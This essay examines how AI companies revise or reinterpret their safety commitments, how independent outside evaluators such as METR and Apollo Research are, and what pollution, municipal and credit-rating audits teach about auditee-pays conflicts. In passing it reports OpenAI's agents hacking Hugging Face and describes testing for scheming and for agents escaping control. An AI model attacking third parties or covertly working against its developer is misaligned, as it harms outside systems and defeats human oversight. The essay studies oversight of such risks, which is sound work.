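A company may also avoid a limit by interpreting its existing wording narrowly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as its first to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The accusation was also legal, because California penalises large developers that break their published frameworks.

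OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High ability in cybersecurity with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said it was confident it had obeyed the law.

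OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading. There is a sensible case for it, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. The company also explained its reading in the system card, so outsiders could challenge it. But it could have corrected the framework before the release. Instead, it decided what its own sentence meant when one meaning would have required more work. Its defence then relied on indirect tests of autonomy, which it had also chosen.

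### Scoring the promises

Two studies have tried to score the companies systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that made the 2023 voluntary commitments or joined them later. It turned eight commitments into 30 indicators and checked each company's public record against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

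The study measures what companies have disclosed, so a company that scores zero for security may still have strong defences that it prefers not to describe. A company can also earn a high score by announcing a practice that it carries out badly. But the result for model weights shows that the public can't tell whether most of these companies kept that promise, nearly two years after the first of them made it.

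*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and most did not specify the level of ability at which the company would pause development.

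This second study grades only the written policy, so a strict framework that a company ignores would score higher than a modest one that a company follows. The grades also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic replaced the policy they covered within about two months. A company that deletes a promise it never meant to keep loses marks, even though readers then know more about what it will do. Neither study can measure how often a company declines to declare a crossing when it should, which is the failure Karnofsky's account gives most reason to fear.

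### What a revisable promise is worth

A promise that a company can revise is still informative if revising it would hurt the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public retreat would lose a company the equivalent of $1 billion in trust, staff and political goodwill. The company would then keep a promise that requires a delay costing $200 million, but abandon one that requires a halt costing $20 billion. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. The company kept its expensive but manageable promise about jailbreaks, and gave up the promise that might have stopped its work for years. Self-set limits are therefore most believable when they require moderate precautions and least believable when they require a long halt.

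A revision is also informative if readers can see it. Suppose that one model in five exceeds its developer's limit, and that half of the developers with such models rewrite the limit and release the model, while the other half hold it back. If readers can't see rewrites, a released model that its developer says is within its limits has an 11% chance of having exceeded the original one. If readers can see every rewrite, they know that any model released under an unchanged limit is within it, as long as the developer measured honestly. They also know to be wary of a model whose limit was rewritten. Even if developers of compliant models rewrite their limits a tenth of the time for innocent reasons, such a model has a 56% chance of having exceeded the old limit.

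Anthropic publishes each version of its limits with the changes marked, which is useful because readers can see what changed. Reinterpreting a limit is more harmful than openly revising it, because the text stays the same and readers may not notice the change. Vague thresholds cause a similar problem, since a company can change how it applies them without editing the text.

Readers learn nothing from a promise if they expect the company to change it whenever it would apply. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicts that a leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically within the rules. If he is right about both, the rules add little to the developer's judgement at the time. He would prefer companies to honour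 a threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count, because those are the cases that show outsiders whether the promise constrains the company.

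## How independent are the outside evaluators?

The public knows how close Anthropic's private figures came to its threshold for AI research because METR saw them and published the result. The reliability of such a check depends partly on the evaluator's skill and partly on its independence from the developer.

Six organisations do much of the outside evaluation for the leading developers. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research tests for *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Transluce investigates how models behave, and SecureBio tests biological risks. The other two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

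| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chose it | Access and time | Who sets the method | Who can edit or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers supply free model use | Developers | Six days on site at OpenAI in one case; staff inside Anthropic since October 2026 | METR, within the agreed access | Developers can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research | Clients, generally at market rates | Developers | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5; four months in a pilot at OpenAI | Apollo, within the agreed access | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
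| Transluce | Mostly donors; no payment for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Six weeks in the pilot | Transluce, reviewing OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| SecureBio | Unclear | Developers | Early versions of some OpenAI models; terms at Anthropic unclear | SecureBio writes its tests; developers set their own thresholds | OpenAI's sample terms require its written approval |
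| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Its government, but developers decide whether to give access | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own staff | Unclear |
| CAISI | US government | Its government, but developers decide whether to give access | Unclear | Its own staff | Unclear |

Some of the gaps exist because the contracts are secret. An appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, and one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential.

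### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, so one evaluator in the table helps fund another. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Companies give METR a significant amount of free model use. The newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this undermines METR's independence, because model use is the main product AI companies sell and METR's share could be worth millions of dollars. METR needs the models for its research and doesn't resell access, so this is a weaker incentive than cash. But METR's work would become more expensive if a company withdrew the free access.

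Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the opposite approach. Apollo generally charges clients the market rate because it thinks evaluators should earn a fair wage from the work. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but an evaluator may still soften a report to win the next contract, as auditors in other industries have done.

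OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. Some decline, but OpenAI doesn't name them. Transluce took no payment for its current work at OpenAI. However, in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. FAR.AI, another research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total.

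A developer can also benefit from choosing its evaluator, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten equally skilled evaluators would rate a model's danger differently, with ratings scattered in a bell curve around the truth. A developer that knew their leanings and hired the most lenient one would, on average, get a rating about 1.5 standard deviations too low.

The leading developers' recent choices don't fit this pattern well, since a company that wanted only praise would probably have chosen a different evaluator. Anthropic brought METR into its offices after METR had found the company's first Risk Report inadequately supported. METR also had deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring and published criticism of it in October 2026, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another assessment, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*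 (2026).

### How much an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. An evaluator with *black-box* access can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, an evaluator can examine the internals fully and train the model further. The paper defines three levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

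| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's three standards, which are "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

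More access can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. An evaluator who has seen the developer's own results can look for what its staff overlooked, and one with enough time can fix a faulty test and run it again. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the study's longest category for access time is more than 20 working days.

Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. Outsiders may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators that work for several companies might take know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

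The access levels are based on earlier research and expert discussion, not on an experiment, so the study doesn't measure how much more accurate an evaluation becomes at each level. They also cover only what an evaluator may see, not what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator with full access but no right to publish could help the developer a great deal without informing the public.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, to review Anthropic's first Risk Report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This was enough for METR to challenge Anthropic's reasoning, but it relied on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied.

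METR had closer access to the evidence when OpenAI asked it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on one week in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the resulting analysis was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own was 37.

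### Who can edit the findings

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 give the company extensive control over what outside testers can publish. Testers must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on their work. Anything an unreleased model produces is confidential, and so are the tester's own results. One excerpt lifts most secrecy after two years and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model, but by then OpenAI has already made its release decision.

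OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are reasonable aims, since an evaluator can make mistakes or reveal a security hole. But the published wording of the approval clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so a tester relies on the company's goodwill to publish an unwelcome finding.

METR obtained better terms for a pilot study in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine private evidence about the risk that AI agents inside the company would go out of control. When METR announced the results, it explained that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over its report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers know whether to allow for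 missing evidence.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Krywko reports that Anthropic would let them publish their findings but could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not remove findings merely for being unfavourable.

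The main argument for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by sending prompts to a model.

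Anthropic put the proposal into practice the next month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it kept the right to redact.

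Anthropic used that right to remove most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusions depend heavily on its judgement.

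OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected tests, and says this isn't comparable to an employee's access.

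Under the agreement, OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. However, it may report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

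Apollo has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. It also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours as fact, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true account that Apollo can't prove.

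Apollo has already used its right to discuss the limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this behavior.

Critics of embedding worry that evaluators will come to like the people they are supposed to judge. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a desk, join the Friday drinks and find that the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects political and commercial interests to decide what companies redact.

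But evaluators need contact with staff. Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are as useless to them as none. A six-week visit limits both the friendships evaluators form and what they can learn. The first embedded AI evaluators started in October, so it is too early to tell whether embedding makes them more lenient. One sign would be if they reached more lenient conclusions than colleagues who had seen the same evidence but never worked at the company.

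### The dispute over METR's personal ties

Some of METR's critics think it was too close to the developers even before anyone gave it office space. The argument became public in September 2026, while companies and the White House were considering who should check frontier AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

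The most specific complaint was that one of the lead outside investigators in the Hugging Face investigation is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Curi also noted that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it doesn't take funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The published dates are consistent with that timing, since METR's analysis came out on 26 August and news of the appointment followed in September. The timing is a good answer to the charge that an investigator was examining a company whose nonprofit board included their spouse, but it doesn't show when Christiano and OpenAI first discussed the position.

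The tie matters more for METR's future work. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. It could deal with this one by keeping the investigator off work on OpenAI.

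Gyges makes a broader case against METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also doubts that a group of about 35 people can monitor a company with thousands of employees, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

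Gyges's financial argument is weaker. The main backers of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the group from which METR was formed, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, a donor's investment in Anthropic would influence METR less directly than a fee from Anthropic would.

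People in the industry reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that developers' former employees are well placed to test their models. That explains why the ties exist and why excluding everyone who has them would leave few competent evaluators, but it doesn't show that the ties are harmless. METR's critical reports on Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence of its independence, although outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator with weaker ties to the developers would have been harsher.

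### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators also write their own rules on independence, and usually report on their own compliance. METR, Transluce and ten other organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique, describes how staff and board members move between these groups, their funders and the developers. For example, a former chief operating officer of METR now sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

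Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) compares the AEF-1 standard with conflict-of-interest rules in science. AEF-1's checklist has a question about whether staff on an evaluation *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about a job that ended last month or may begin next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

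This gap has already affected METR's reports. One of the evaluators in its November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own account of its process, which Bak-Coleman cites, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed a serious conflict.

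Another weakness is that AEF-1 forbids control of the evaluator by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by a rival, which might gain from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations apply a stricter rule when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

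AEF-1 also can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether developers will invite them back. No disclosure rule could remove that worry while developers decide who gets access, though Bak-Coleman counts this limit as a flaw in the standard. Government evaluators have the same worry.

Outside evaluators also keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to the people directly involved. The policy covers unreleased models, METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies. METR needs some of this secrecy because developers wouldn't share unreleased models with a group that leaked. But an evaluator that decides which of its own relationships to keep confidential has the same control over publication that makes a developer's system card hard to trust.

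Evaluators also have freedom in choosing their methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns against using the words "auditing" and "verifying" when there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. METR had earlier said that it never meant to claim to have audited anything. Without an agreed method, two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and their funders' concerns may influence which risks they study. Donors who fear catastrophe might reward an alarming result, which would bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a developer's fee.

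Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove each of a developer's specific safety claims in a public report. This would make it easier to see what an evaluator had tested and left out, though the developer would still choose the wording of the claims. To address conflicts of interest, Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its ties and publish the result. METR would choose and pay its own auditor, but would at least no longer be the only judge of its own independence.

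## What happens when the audited company picks and pays its auditor?

If METR hired an accounting firm to review its ties, the firm would know that a harsh report might lose it the client. Economists have long studied this problem, which arises whenever an organisation chooses and pays its own auditor. The arrangement, called *auditee-pays*, is standard for company accounts and common for credit ratings and product certification. There have been too few AI audits to measure how much this arrangement distorts them, but there is good evidence from other industries.

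### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required plants that were likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

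The regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and people in the trade said that one could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

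The researchers and the regulator tested a different system for two years from 2009. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced spot checks, repeating a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the spot checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

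Late in the second year, the researchers also ran spot checks at plants in the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting them. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the spot checks found levels above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

| System | Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Spot-check readings in the same range |
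|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant in the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

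About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this gap came from a few extreme readings at the other plants, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped those readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollution, but the original study found a clear fall only in water pollution.

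The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since an honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

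### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment measures only the combined effect of the reforms, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors at these plants reported higher pollution from the first season, before the bonuses began, so random assignment, the flat fee and the spot checks together must have had some effect. When the bonuses started, reported pollution at these plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the old system stayed flat. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonuses helped, but they also reallocated auditors at the start of that year, which may explain part of the rise.

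The evidence for the spot checks is weaker. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients was spot-checked, probably because they realised it could happen again. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

The parts also depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Without spot checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor would have to skimp on it.

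An Italian reform helps separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Italian towns must have their budgets audited, and mayors used to control the choice of auditor. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. National rules already kept fees within a narrow range, and the reform didn't change them. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used data from 5,603 towns to compare those that switched early with those that switched later.

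Drawing auditors at random removed many of their local ties. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both shares were about 1% or less. Towns with randomly drawn auditors spent 9% more on repaying debt and improved their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, and did not cut spending.

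The reform also ended reappointments, which had given auditors a reason to please the mayor. Its effects were larger in towns whose last chosen auditor was in a first term and could be reappointed than in towns whose auditor was in a second term and could not. This suggests that the hope of repeat business biases auditors even when the client can't bargain much over the fee. An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, may still want them to invite it back.

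Vannutelli measured whether budgets moved towards the national government's goals, not whether audits became more accurate. New auditors also joined the pool, and they account for much of the effect in small towns. But the reform had sizeable effects in larger towns too, which could draw only experienced municipal auditors.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials choose who audits whom. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed cost, so they still fund the audits but can't negotiate the price. In Italy, by contrast, large towns regained the power to choose the heads of their audit committees in 2019.

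### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched about four years before Standard and Poor's (S&P), which did so in July 1974. The gap created a natural experiment, because both agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

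Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was equivalent to about one bond in five moving up a full rating category. That lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year at the time.

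S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, since S&P might have been too strict before, but a general correction would have raised other ratings too.

The conflict of interest had a modest effect on ordinary corporate bond ratings but became much more serious when agencies rated complex securities built from home loans. Many of these securities received top ratings, and their heavy losses helped to destabilise the financial system in 2008. Moody's employees later testified to Congress that after the company went public, it encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share at the expense of its reputation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency that rated such securities. The team that monitored existing ratings judged the securities more accurately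 than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, so the agency had better judgement in-house than its published ratings reflected. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades.

Issuer fees don't fully explain the rating agencies' failure, because an agency with no conflict of interest could also have been wrong about house prices. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that the issuer-pays model produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years.

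This defence shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but an agency can do that and still rate every one of them too highly. Investors who bought top-rated securities because they thought them almost risk-free also needed the ratings to be right about how risky each security was. The same applies to AI thresholds, because an evaluator can correctly report that one model is less dangerous than another and still be wrong about whether either is safe to release.

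Charging investors instead creates a different conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of their own study, gives preliminary evidence that raters skew their ratings to suit their clients' investments. An investor who already owns a bond, for instance, may not want it downgraded. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny apparently discouraged it. Investors also have little reason to pay for a rating that they can read for free once it is public.

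### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had built its reputation over decades, but it collapsed within a year. This is strong evidence that the fear of losing a valuable reputation is not enough to keep an auditor honest.

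Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which severely restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, this restriction seems to have worked, while rating agencies' income from other services remains a source of conflict. The act also weakened managers' control by having a committee of outside directors hire the auditor. But the company still chose and paid its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, and Congress declined.

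The act's most important innovation was creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation with legal power to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, this ended more than 50 years in which the profession had regulated itself. The board inspects each audit firm every year or every three years, depending on how many public companies the firm audits.

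Inspection gives auditors a reason to be careful even though the client still picks and pays them, because the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. That reason is stronger when inspectors are more likely to notice a bad audit and when the board punishes it more severely.

Auditors in Gujarat's old system became more accurate after a spot check, even though the plants they audited still chose and paid them. This is some tentative evidence that a second check can help without changing who pays the auditor. That is encouraging for AI, because a second check may be easier to introduce than a new way of paying auditors.

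### Would the same remedies work for AI?

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare the result with a legal limit. Brundage and colleagues observe that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and that evaluators often do not state the criteria for passing or failing a model. Nobody can yet pay AI evaluators a bonus for accuracy, as Gujarat did with its auditors, because of these gaps.

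A second evaluator could spot-check a result by running the same test on the same model, with the same tools and number of attempts, and comparing the scores. This would expose an invented result or an undisclosed change of method. It wouldn't show whether the test was any good, because both evaluators could follow the same weak procedure and get the same scores.

Carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, may be a closer parallel than pollution. An auditor must judge how much carbon would have entered the atmosphere without a project such as forest protection, and nobody can observe that directly. Cynthia Giles, one of the researchers who examined 95 offset projects that auditors had approved, told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that the claim of independent assurance was "not supported by science or by 20 years of experience".

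Verra, the registry that had certified the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers chose these 95 projects from 2,485 because they already knew the projects had overstated their credits. Verra has an interest in the dispute, but its objection is sound. A sample of known failures can show that auditors missed problems, but not how often they do. Likewise, looking only at AI models that caused incidents after evaluators approved them can't show how often evaluators miss problems.

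AI also has far fewer auditors and clients, which makes both random assignment and spot checks harder.

| | Gujarat | Italian towns | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible auditors | 42 firms in the first year | More than 150,000 registered accountants | Probably a few hundred specialist staff |
| Clients | 473 plants | 5,603 towns in the study | About a dozen with published safety frameworks |
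| Agreed measure | Legal limits for each pollutant | National budget rules | None for dangerous capability |
| Who can act on a bad report | The state regulator | The national audit court | Mainly the developer |

Random assignment works only if several auditors can do the job. AI evaluators specialise, so a draw among all of them might assign an expert on deception to assess a biological risk. Limiting the draw to qualified biologists might leave only one or two candidates. Guaranteed work could attract newcomers, as it did in Italy, where almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list. But they were already qualified accountants, and AI evaluators would take longer to train.

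Spot checks also deter less when each auditor has few clients. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 plants. If each plant has an independent one-in-five chance of a spot check, a team that fakes all 15 reports has only about a 3.5% chance of avoiding every check. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that fakes reports for all three of its clients has a 51% chance. A scheme for AI would need to check most or all evaluations, which it could probably afford because there are so few.

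Having few clients also makes each one more valuable to the auditor. The rise in S&P's ratings for bonds that probably carried higher fees suggests that a client's value can influence judgement. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a market with few auditors may have an advantage, because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. But they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Outside scrutiny of AI evaluators may help, since critics can follow a handful of well-known organisations more closely than thousands of obscure ones.

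Changing who pays could reduce the conflict, but every payer has interests of its own. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, an industry-wide levy and a fund run by a regulator as possible sources of money. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares about the losses its policy covers, and others would bear most of the harm from a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

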